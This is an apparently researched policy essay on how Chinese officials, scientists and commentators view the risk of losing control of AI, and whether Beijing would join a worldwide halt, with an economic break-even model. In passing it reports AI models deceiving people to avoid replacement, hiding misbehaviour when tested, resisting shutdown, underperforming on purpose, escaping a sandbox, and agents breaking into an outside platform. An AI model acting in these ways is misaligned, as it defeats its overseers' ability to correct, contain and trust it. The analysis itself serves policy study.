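Chinese regulators have warned since 2024 that AI could escape human control, and in November 2026 a writer in the Communist Party's theory journal warned that it could threaten human survival. No official text calls for a halt. When the head of an American AI company proposed slowing AI development in September 2026, Beijing treated his plan as an attempt to hold China back, partly because he had asked for tighter chip controls in the same essay.

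### Official warnings since 2024

In September 2024, China's cyberspace regulator oversaw the release of an AI safety framework that contained the country's first official account of AI escaping control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that the framework's drafters could not rule out a future AI obtaining resources on its own, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power, until it competed with humans for control. In a revised version a year later, they added that AI might first make a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence. They also made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles, and an expert commentary on the regulator's website linked that principle to human survival.

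This is close to the scenario that worries MIRI, except that MIRI's argument doesn't require AI to become self-aware. The framework is only guidance for developers and has less force than a law.

In May 2026 the regulator issued joint guidelines on AI agents. Developers must get better at detecting, blocking and reversing improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over agents' decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" beside data poisoning and ordinary software flaws, so officials probably had in mind an agent deleting a company's files more than an AI takeover. Even so, the guidelines matter more to companies than the framework because they apply to products already on sale.

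At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. A speech by Xi has more authority than any ministry's document, and officials have repeated the phrase since. But he did not describe what an uncontrolled AI might do. Safety was the second of his four points, and the first was openness and innovation.

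The strongest warning came on 16 November, in an essay in *Qiushi* under the name Qing Yuan. The author writes that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals humans did not intend, which could endanger human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Some Chinese readers, jacquesthibs notes, take the term translated as "intelligence explosion", *zhineng baofa*, to mean a looser "intelligence burst".

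The warning is one sentence in a long essay, at the end of a paragraph about deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and military algorithms that might escalate a conflict by mistake. The journal's website republished the sentence eleven days later in a shorter article, so the editors evidently stood by it.

Qing Yuan proposes modest remedies, which a companion article repeats. They call for governments to set red lines, leave industry reasonable room to experiment, and let each country choose how to regulate. Governments would start by working together on subjects nobody considers sensitive, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and build trust from there. The author does not say where the red lines should be. A compute limit could in principle be one of them, but a single worldwide ceiling on training would conflict with the principle that each country chooses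 its own rules.

An essay in *Qiushi* shows what the party lets its members read and discuss, but it does not always indicate what the government will do. In June the same website carried a piece from the party journal *Red Flag Manuscript* that took nearly the opposite view. In it, Yang Jianlei described AI as a tool without consciousness or values of its own, and warned that panic about machines replacing people could lead to strategic misjudgement. Both views seem to be acceptable in the party press, which suggests that the leadership has not settled on one.

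### The reaction to Amodei's proposal

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay proposing that developers pace their progress to gain time to manage the risks. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed it. But Amodei also wanted Washington to stop sales of powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Stan (2026) adds in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei asked for action against smuggling and against Chinese use of data centres abroad. Two months later, the United States restricted those data centres.

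The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) reports that the *Global Times*, a state-backed tabloid, called the essay a "Cold War playbook". China's commerce ministry called it further proof that the United States wanted "technological hegemony". These reactions mix objections to the chip controls with objections to slowing down, and only the objections to slowing down would count against a worldwide ban itself.

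Most of the criticism was about the chip controls. The *Global Times* complained of "technological barriers" and China's exclusion from AI governance. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the paper that Amodei accepted that a slowdown would eventually need China's cooperation, yet wanted to widen America's lead by restricting Chinese chips, computing power and models. That description is fair, because the proposal would have required China to slow down with fewer chips than before while American companies kept theirs.

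Some Chinese experts also objected to slowing down. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quotes Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, who said a leader whose advantage is shrinking wants "everyone else to slow down". Ma predicted that no company would slow down. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead.

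Asked about slowing down AI development, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering", confrontation and vicious competition would only hamper good governance of AI, and called for open and inclusive development. This is the closest thing to an official rejection of a slowdown, but it does not amount to rejecting a halt that would bind the United States equally, because no government had proposed one.

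An agreement like the MIRI draft would meet Ma's objection better than Amodei's plan did, since inspectors would check that American companies had stopped too. It would only partly meet Xiang's objection, because although China could buy chips more easily, the United States would gain a veto over Chinese chipmaking machines, which Beijing could fairly describe as a technological barrier.

The *Global Times* accused Amodei of using the danger of losing control of AI as cover, but it also cited that danger to oppose export controls. It argued that keeping China out of AI innovation would raise the "risks of loss of control".

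Chinese doubts that the United States would stop were reasonable. Two days after Amodei's essay, President Trump dismissed the calls to slow down and said that "whoever wins AI wins". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said the United States could not have a moratorium without losing its edge over China. Thompson describes the same reasoning among Americans who worry about AI: the United States cannot slow down unless China does, China will not, and therefore nobody can. Ma makes nearly the same argument with the countries reversed. Each side uses its prediction about the other as a reason not to make an offer, so neither prediction is properly tested.

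### What Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026

Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. In September they agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". American officials now use that term for AI in general, so their statements about "super intelligence" are easy to overinterpret.

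The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese record of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, which comes after mentions of trade, drugs, illegal immigration and online fraud. It reports that Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate more closely against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The record presents this as Xi's position, not as a joint commitment.

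The American account went further. Trump said the next day that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI and that AI should not act on its own in major military operations, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

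The Chinese record does not mention any military agreement. Bessent may have overstated what Xi accepted, or Beijing may have preferred not to publicise a commitment whose terms were still vague. Both countries would first have to decide what counts as "major". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a weaker source, says the presidents talked about superintelligence with interest but did not discuss how to define it.

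Neither side announced anything that would limit what companies may build. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the day of the meeting Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could control AI. Bessent said competition between the two countries would not affect the agreement, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

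Washington had tightened its chip restrictions three days before the meeting. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought this would test the improvement in relations. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The safety channel could one day be used to discuss verification. But in late 2026 Xi sounded more interested in joint AI safety work than Trump did, and neither had proposed a halt.

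### Chinese scientists, scholars and AI developers

Several of China's best-known computer scientists take the danger of losing control of AI seriously. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), an article in *Science*, warns of "an irreversible loss of human control" over AI systems that act on their own. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, were among its co-authors, as was Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's institute for AI governance.

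In October 2025 some Chinese scientists went further and joined an international statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until the public supported it and scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe. Such a prohibition would be very close to a worldwide ban on advanced AI development.

Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences explained the statement in a January 2026 interview with *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper. He said the central risks of superintelligence were failed alignment (AI whose goals do not match human values) and loss of control, and that a slight mismatch could become a catastrophe as AI grew more capable. He pointed to studies in which existing models deceived people to avoid replacement, and hid bad behaviour when they detected that they were being tested. China Daily published English excerpts from what appears to be the same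 interview, under the headline "Better slow than sorry". It added that the views were not necessarily its own, according to Macau Post Daily's *Superintelligence development*.

Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* examines three others in detail. Huang Tiejun, who chairs a state-backed laboratory in Beijing, signed a 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause on models more powerful than GPT-4. He later said that the answer to a sharper spear was a stronger shield, which suggests he now prefers better defences to slower progress. His laboratory has produced little safety research. Zhou Bowen, who runs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wants safety and capability to advance at the same rate, and his laboratory does some of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities. Zhang Bo, a founder of Chinese AI research and chief scientist of a company that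 sells AI security, thinks intelligence conflicts with full obedience because an intelligent machine needs some freedom to act.

Other scholars question the proposed remedies more than the danger. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai, of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, argue against modelling AI control on nuclear arms control. They think the comparison hides real differences between the technologies, and that a Cold War framework leaves out everyone except the United States and China. Both criticisms could apply to the MIRI draft, since it borrows from arms control treaties and starts with a two-member council.

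Tang Shiqi, dean of international studies at Peking University, believes AI already reasons more rigorously than the best human minds. He expects relations between people and AI to be complicated and dangerous as long as people deceive and fight each other. Yet he concludes that people should learn to live with AI rather than simply set its path in advance.

Foreign-policy specialists favour small steps towards cooperation. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) draws on 14 rounds of unofficial talks between Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution in Washington. Xiao Qian reports that many experts on both sides have similar concerns about where AI is heading. Sun Chenghao includes loss of control among the risks that no country can manage alone, but he thinks weak trust and the difficulty of verification rule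 out much cooperation on strategic weapons for now. He suggests starting with shared methods for assessing risk. Negotiators could use these methods in a ban, though Sun does not propose a ban.

The heads of Chinese AI companies say much less about extinction than their American counterparts, though Tang Jie of Zhipu calls self-improving AI a risk to human oversight. Michael Parekh, who writes a newsletter on AI, looked for Chinese equivalents of the long essays on risk by American laboratory leaders and found none (*The AI Existential Risk Essays, US vs China*, 2026). Chinese executives may worry less, or they may see no benefit in publicly frightening a government that can close their companies.

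In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Irene Zhang (2026) translates an unusually frank blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek engineer who expects AI to match his work within a year. He keeps going because other companies would build the same thing if he stopped, and he calls the result a "cruel arms race". A ban that bound everyone would remove that reason to continue. But Liu also wants the most advanced AI to be open and cheap for all, and he particularly distrusts Anthropic with it. He might accept a ban that stopped every laboratory, but he would surely oppose one that left Anthropic ahead.

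These views come from people who chose to speak, so they don't show what share of Chinese researchers would support a halt. Logogram picked its three scientists because they were among the most vocal, and Thompson interviewed a dozen specialists on China and AI. Most of the statements are probably sincere. Logogram points out that scientists made many of them in Chinese, to audiences in China, which makes it unlikely that they were meant to mislead foreigners. Experts also have some freedom to disagree when the leadership has not taken a firm position.

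It is less clear whether China's leaders listen to the people who worry about losing control of AI. A ChinaTalk contributor notes that everyone with enough technical knowledge to brief the government also has a stake in the AI race.

### Belief, bargaining or image

Chinese leaders might warn about losing control because they believe in the danger, because they want something for cooperating, such as an end to chip controls, or because they want to look responsible. They could have more than one of these motives. Qing Yuan blames unilateral export controls for the lack of trust that is delaying joint work on risk, which is consistent with both believing in the danger and bargaining over the controls. ChinaTalk's writers disagree about Xi. One compares his July speech to his 2017 address at Davos, where he promised openness shortly before China put economic pressure on its neighbours. Another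 thinks the leadership is genuinely concerned, and cites a planning official who spoke in June about preventing AI risks and exploring joint oversight.

Words alone should not change anyone's estimate much, because a government can publish a warning at almost no cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that China's leaders seriously fear extinction. A warning like the one in *Qiushi* might have a 60% chance of appearing if they do and a 30% chance if they don't:

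(0.20 × 0.60) ÷ (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.30) ≈ 33%

A binding limit on how capable Chinese models may become would be much more telling. If it had a 30% chance of appearing when the leaders are afraid and only a 2% chance otherwise:

(0.20 × 0.30) ÷ (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.02) ≈ 79%

The table compares three kinds of behaviour that would help to separate the motives.

| Behaviour | Belief | Bargaining | Image | Record by late 2026 |
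|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on safety | Grows even where foreigners will not notice | Little change | Goes to conferences and showpiece institutes | Strong work in Shanghai, much less at some other state laboratories |
| Limits on Chinese developers | Cover dangerous abilities, at a real cost to companies | Come only in exchange for something | Cost companies little | Rules on agents; no known limit on training |
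| Proposals for verification | Include access to Chinese sites | Depend on concessions over chips | Stay general | No detailed proposal for advanced AI seems to exist |

The lack of limits on training is weaker evidence than it seems that Beijing doesn't believe in the risk. If the United States kept building more capable AI, a Chinese halt would do little to prevent extinction, so even a government that feared extinction might let training continue. A detailed proposal for inspections would be better evidence that Beijing takes the risk seriously. Beijing could make one without first slowing its own companies, and a government that only wanted to look responsible would have little reason to make an offer that the United States might accept.

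Beijing's handling of one recent model suggests that it does not yet consider loss of control urgent. In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute found that Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had got around its sandbox, the closed test environment meant to keep it away from outside systems. No Chinese agency seems to have commented in public. American models have done similar things. In July, escaped OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Qing Yuan's remark about models breaking free could refer to either case, since the essay names no company.

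Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and ChinaTalk found no sign that officials had examined it closely beforehand. One ChinaTalk writer says the government does not appear to check new models for dangerous abilities in hacking or biology.

That may be changing. Reuters reported in July that regulators were considering barring the most powerful future models from public release or restricting them to use inside China. Four ChinaTalk writers predicted how Beijing would handle the first Chinese model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos. Three gave the highest or joint-highest odds, between 45% and 65%, to a staged release that began with ministries and trusted companies. The fourth thought the government would most likely keep the model secret.

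Such restrictions would show that Beijing fears powerful AI in the wrong hands, but developers could still train the models. Chen Yixin raised the cyber threat in his September essay too. That month, researchers in California showed how AI tools could help an attacker mount a major breach of WeChat, the app much of China uses for daily life, according to a column by Catherine Thorbecke in Jewish World Review.

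Washington could learn more by making a direct offer than by reading Chinese journals. If it proposed a joint halt with inspections on both sides and no new chip controls, Beijing would have to say which terms it objected to. The Trump administration has shown no interest in making that offer.

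## Weighing the losses against the risk of extinction

By the simplest calculation, a ban that left Chinese consumption 6% lower would be worth joining for China if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 6 percentage points. In more careful calculations, the threshold ranges from 1 to over 20 percentage points, depending mainly on how much people value extra income and what AI would do for medicine. China's leaders would also have to believe that the ban would work, and their distrust of Washington could outweigh all the other factors.

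### The simplest comparison

The calculation needs three numbers:

- *L*, the share of future consumption that China would lose under the ban
- *p*, the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone if there is no ban
- *q*, the chance that the ban holds and prevents that catastrophe

Extinction would cost China all its future consumption. A ban that cuts the chance of extinction by p × q therefore saves that share of future consumption on average, and joining pays if:

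p × q > L

The fall in extinction probability at which the two sides are equal is the break-even risk. Two cases show how much it can vary:

- AI would have added 0.3 points of growth a year for 20 years: L = 1 − 1/1.003^20 ≈ 6%
- AI would have added 3.5 points a year for 10 years: L = 1 − 1/1.035^10 ≈ 29%

The first rate is within the range of the better-documented growth forecasts. The second probably came from misreading a ten-year total, but it can represent a future in which AI greatly speeds up research. Both values of L are on the high side for their growth rates, because the loss builds up gradually and China might catch up after the ban ended.

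If the ban were certain to work, p would have to exceed 6% in the first case and 29% in the second. If it had only a 50% chance of working, both thresholds would double.

The simple rule slightly understates the case for the ban because it counts lost consumption even in futures where the ban fails to prevent extinction. With that error corrected, joining is worthwhile if p exceeds L ÷ (L + q × (1 − L)). The table gives the lowest p at which joining is worthwhile under each rule.

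| Chance the ban works (q) | 6% loss, simple rule | 6% loss, corrected | 29% loss, simple rule | 29% loss, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6% | 6% | 29% | 29% |
| 75% | 8% | 8% | 39% | 35% |
| 50% | 12% | 11% | 58% | 45% |
| 25% | 24% | 20% | Never pays | 62% |
| 10% | 60% | 39% | Never pays | 80% |

The Stanford economist Charles Jones notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) that the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At a 10% risk, accepting a 6% loss makes sense only if the ban has a nearly 60% chance of working. MIRI thinks catastrophe is the most likely outcome, and at a 60% risk, even a ban with a 10% chance of working would be worth a 6% loss.

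### Why extra consumption counts for less than life

The simple rule treats a year of life as worth only what a person consumes in it, but people value their lives at far more. In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times the average American's annual consumption.

Extra consumption also matters less as people get richer. Economists often describe this with a utility function, which gives each level of consumption *c* a score. One of the versions Jones uses is:

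utility = 7 − 1/c

Here c = 1 is average American consumption today. Being dead scores 0, and an average American scores 6. Doubling that person's consumption raises the score only to 6.5, and no amount of consumption would raise it above 7.

Jones uses functions of this type to calculate how large a one-time risk of extinction people should accept for AI that raises growth from 2% to 10% a year. The function above gives 4.9%, which would rise only to 7.1% if AI made everyone infinitely rich at once. With the logarithmic function that some economists prefer, in which extra consumption loses its value much more slowly, people should accept a 35% risk for the faster growth.

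The same method works for China's two cases. Suppose first that Chinese people under the ban consume as much as Americans do today. In the first case they would score about 6.06 without the ban, and in the second about 6.29. The break-even risk is the share of that score that the ban takes away:

- First case: 1 − 6/6.06 ≈ 1%
- Second case: 1 − 6/6.29 ≈ 5%

However, Chinese people are much poorer than Americans, and Jones points out that poorer people have more reason to take risks for growth. If Chinese people consume a third as much as Americans do, their score under the ban is only 4, and the break-even risks rise to about 4% and 18%. The logarithmic function gives about 1% and 7%, so the result for China depends heavily on which function is used, and economists have not settled that choice.

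### Why longer lives raise the break-even risk

AI might also help people live longer, and extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does. Jones considers AI that cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With the utility function above, the acceptable risk of extinction rises from 4.9% to 29%.

This compares AI medicine with never having it, whereas a ban might only delay it. If people discount the future by 1% a year on top of their own risk of dying, as Jones assumes, waiting for this medical advance would cost:

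- 5 years' delay: 2% of the value of future life
- 10 years' delay: 5%
- 20 years' delay: 8%
- Never getting it: 25%

The next table assumes the ban is certain to work and adds each refinement in turn. The last row also assumes that the medical advance arrives late by exactly the length of the ban.

| Method | 0.3 points for 20 years | 3.5 points for 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 6% | 29% |
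| Diminishing returns, at American consumption | 1% | 5% |
| Diminishing returns, at a third of American consumption | 4% | 18% |
| The same, with AI medicine delayed | 12% | 22% |

In the first case, the medicine matters more than all the lost growth. The last row probably overstates the losses from a ban, because doubling life expectancy is an extreme assumption and the MIRI draft encourages work on drug discovery and diagnosis. But advocates of a ban who discuss only GDP leave out what may be the largest loss.

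Caring more about future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. In Jones's model, if AI makes everyone infinitely rich but does nothing for health, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from about 30% to 91%, because so many future people would enjoy the longer lives. The 91% figure seems a better reason to doubt the model than to accept that much risk. Jones notes that the model treats a 10% chance of everyone dying as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, which many would reject.

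In the model, society also chooses only once between using AI and never using it. Jones says it may be best to wait until researchers can lower the risk, and MIRI wants a halt for that purpose. *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs* adds a pause to the model, and corrected code from 2025 shows that a pause of some length is best under certain assumptions.

Jones's 2025 paper offers a rough check on the 1% in the table. American officials value a life at about $10 million, or 180 times what an average person consumes in a year. Cutting the risk of death by one percentage point is therefore worth 1.8 years of consumption. In the first case, someone with 40 years left would lose an average of about 3% of their consumption over the first 20 years and 6% over the next 20, which also adds up to 1.8 years of consumption.

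Neither calculation counts people not yet born. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to show that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. But in about a third of Jones's simulations, the best amount to spend on reducing AI risk was zero, because the risk was very low or the spending did little to reduce it. By the same reasoning, if China thought a ban would not work, it would do best to give up nothing for one.

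### What a government would add

China's government would weigh four considerations besides its people's expected welfare. All the numbers below are invented to show how far each could move the simple break-even risk of 6%.

**Party survival.** Lawfare describes a tacit bargain in which Chinese citizens accept one-party rule in return for rising living standards. If slower growth under a ban raised the party's chance of losing power by two percentage points, and its leaders considered losing power as bad as extinction, the break-even risk would rise to 8%. But more capable AI could also threaten the party, through mass unemployment or tools it could not censor. If a ban instead lowered the party's chance of losing power by three points, the break-even risk would fall to 3%.

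**Rank against the United States.** Suppose China's leaders would give up 3% of national consumption to stop the American lead from growing. A ban that stopped the lead from growing would lower the break-even risk from 6% to 3%, while one that let the lead grow would raise it to 9%. With effective inspections, the first outcome is more likely. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reports that Chinese officials worry someone could use Anthropic's Mythos against China as a cyber weapon. A ban would leave Mythos in place but stop Anthropic from training a more capable successor.

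China's exports of AI hardware would fall within months of a ban, while the catastrophe might be many years away. A leader who discounts the future by 5% a year gives an event 15 years from now about half the weight of one today. If all the costs came immediately, the break-even risk would double to about 12%. The actual increase would be smaller because the loss of productivity also builds up over time.

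The costs are also more certain than the danger. Suppose one in ten of a leader's advisers puts the chance of extinction at 20% and the rest put it at 0.5%. The average is about 2.5%, but a leader who follows the majority would act on 0.5% and refuse nearly any ban, even though the minority has made a serious argument.

The benefit of a ban would be spread over everyone alive, while much of the loss would fall on a few companies, laboratories and ministries with access to the leadership. If a tenth of the loss fell on groups whose interests the government weighs five times as heavily as other people's, it would act as if L were 8.4% instead of 6%.

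Beijing might also think it has less to lose than the forecasts imply. Jamestown's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* reports that Chinese academics and engineers increasingly doubt that AI will become a new source of growth, and that some fear relying on it could worsen the economy's structural problems. A leader who shared these doubts would use a smaller value for L.

### Stopping alone and stopping together

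China could stop developing advanced AI without a treaty, but it would gain very little by doing so. If the chance of extinction with no ban is 10%, with 8 points from AI built in the United States and other countries and 2 from AI built in China, then stopping alone would still leave an 8% chance.

| Who stops | Largest fall in risk | Does China pay? |
|---|---|---|
| China alone | 2 points | Yes |
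| United States and others, without China | 8 points | No |
| Everyone, under a ban certain to work | 10 points | Yes |
| Everyone, under a ban with an even chance of working | 5 points | Yes |

With a break-even risk of 4%, China would gain from the joint ban even if it had only a 50% chance of working, but would lose by stopping alone. Stopping alone might cut the risk by less than 2 percentage points. Chinese companies are behind American ones, so their stopping would delay the first superintelligence only if it persuaded the Americans to slow down. China would also fall further behind the United States.

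China would find the second row most tempting, because it would get most of the safety without giving anything up. But Chinese companies would keep improving their models while the American ones stayed frozen, and once the Chinese models were ahead, the risk from China would grow.

### The case that Beijing would refuse

The most developed Chinese argument against a pause is in Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), by five researchers at an AI governance centre in Shanghai. It responds to a proposal that Anthropic made in June 2026, three months before its chief executive's essay on pacing AI.

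The researchers argue that major states treat technological independence and fast progress as matters of national security, so no state wants to limit itself. They doubt that anyone could check compliance, because a company can train AI secretly in a private data centre and inspectors cannot easily see a new algorithm. In May 2026 the US Department of Defense agreed with eight technology firms to run their AI on its classified networks, which would make inspection harder. Developers might also release several generations of models while diplomats were negotiating. Thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source groups work on AI, and no agreement could cover them all.

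Most of this is an argument that q, the chance that a ban would work, is close to zero. A ban with a 5% chance of working would cut a 50% risk of extinction by only 2.5 percentage points. A Chinese leader could therefore accept MIRI's view of the danger and still refuse a ban.

Others put more weight on what China would give up. Gao Wen, who directs a major laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on the national committee that advises on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026 that "development is paramount" (Faisal, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, 2026). He thinks regulation should make AI trustworthy without holding it back. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia calls AI a "core sovereignty capability" that Beijing will not put at risk after spending years narrowing the gap (The News International, *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?*, 2026).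 If China's leaders see AI as part of sovereignty, they may be unwilling to give it up for any reduction in risk.

American politics strengthens China's case for refusing a ban. In September 2026, President Trump called fears of extinction from AI a "hoax". A Chinese leader would have to ask whether the United States would keep to a ban meant to prevent a danger its president did not believe in.

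The argument about verification is the strongest part of this case, but it applies less well to a treaty between governments. The researchers at Fudan University were criticising a pause organised by companies, partly because no state would enforce it, and Gao was also answering American company heads. Small developers are numerous, but they matter less than one might expect, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips and outsiders can usually find sites of that size. China signed the nuclear test ban in 1996, which shows that a state that is behind will sometimes limit itself.

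### The case that Beijing would accept

MIRI makes the fullest case that China would cooperate. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects official statements going back to 2017. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Vice-premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos in 2025 that reckless competition between countries would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that everyone ignores.

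The most technical statement is the third version of the safety framework from the committee that sets China's cybersecurity and AI standards, released in September 2026. It cites signs that AI is starting to improve itself and calls for watching whether the speed and direction of that improvement could exceed human control. It also lists deception and disobedience among the risks from models, and mentions industry reports of models resisting shutdown and deliberately doing badly in tests. According to The News International, Gabriel Wagner, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, told The Guardian that the Chinese government and Anthropic's chief executive have more in common on these risks than people assume.

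Some statements by Chinese officials and experts fit a joint halt better than MIRI's general quotations do. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, said in September 2026 that China and the US should "jointly install guardrails and brakes" instead of racing, according to *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026). Chen (2026) reports in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* that Chinese experts told the *Global Times* that naming a winner would not remove the shared dangers.

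A Chinese official who favoured a ban could draw on these points to argue that it would serve China's interests. The United States is ahead, so it is the more likely source of both a runaway AI and a decisive military advantage. A ban would prevent both, and China would keep its existing models. On this view, China would gain protection from American AI by giving up ambitions it might not have achieved anyway.

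This argument's weak point is that nobody in the Chinese government seems to have made it in public. MIRI, which campaigns for a halt, chose the statements that support cooperation. Most of these statements call for rules, monitoring and shared institutions, which a government can want while it builds more capable AI. "Brakes" might mean a way to switch off a dangerous system rather than a limit on training.

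A shock could change leaders' minds faster than better arguments could. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* points out that the Cuban Missile Crisis helped bring about nuclear treaties and that the Chernobyl disaster led to rules on reporting nuclear accidents. An AI accident would raise the leaders' estimate of p in the formula. It could also raise q, because each government would have more reason to believe the other was frightened too.

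The case for refusal fits Beijing's behaviour in late 2026 better. But it depends much more on distrust than on any Chinese calculation that the growth is worth the danger. Negotiators could do something about distrust, but little about a government that understood the risk and wanted to take it.

### Terms that would reduce China's loss

Negotiators could also make L smaller. The examples start from the 6% loss and use invented values for each concession.

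| Term | How it helps China | Example |
|---|---|---|
| People may keep using existing models | China keeps the growth that today's AI supplies | If existing AI adds another 0.3 points a year, L is 6% instead of 11% |
| Members share benefits | China gets medical and scientific results from permitted AI | If half the medical gains arrive on time, the cost of a 20-year delay falls from 8% to 4% |
| The United States relaxes export controls | China runs existing models on better or cheaper chips | If this is worth 0.05 points a year, L falls to 5% |
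| Limits apply in phases, with an early end if the risk falls | Firms have time to adjust, and the ban may be shorter | If the ban lasts 10 years instead of 20, L falls to 3% |

Permission to use existing models is the most valuable of these for ordinary growth, so China would want the treaty to grant it explicitly.

Sharing benefits among members would reduce China's medical losses more than its other losses. Scher and colleagues suggest attracting members by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. A treaty could go further by pooling medical data and computing power for drug discovery and letting every member make the resulting drugs. This would do little harm to the United States' military position, although American drug companies would object to giving up patents.

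Relief from export controls would address China's most frequent complaint, but it could weaken the ban, because more chips in China would make it easier to break the agreement quickly. Suppose relief cut L from 6% to 5% but also cut the ban's chance of working from 50% to 40%. By the simple rule, joining would become worthwhile at a p of 12.5% instead of 12%, so China would be slightly worse off with the concession. Chips that inspectors could monitor remotely would avoid some of this problem. Even some American specialists who favour talks with China oppose trading chips for promises about safety.

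Phased limits might raise trust as well as reduce the loss. Scher and colleagues include a plan that reaches the full agreement in stages. The two governments could begin by counting chips, then test inspections at a few sites, and only then stop the largest training runs. Each could see whether the other complied before giving up anything important.

But developers would keep building more capable AI during the early stages. If a fifth of the danger came in those years, a phased ban could remove at most four-fifths of it. Phasing would still be worthwhile if it raised the ban's chance of working afterwards from 30% to 50%, since it would then remove 40% of the danger on average (0.8 × 50%) instead of 30%. Phasing would be a mistake if the catastrophe were only two or three years away.
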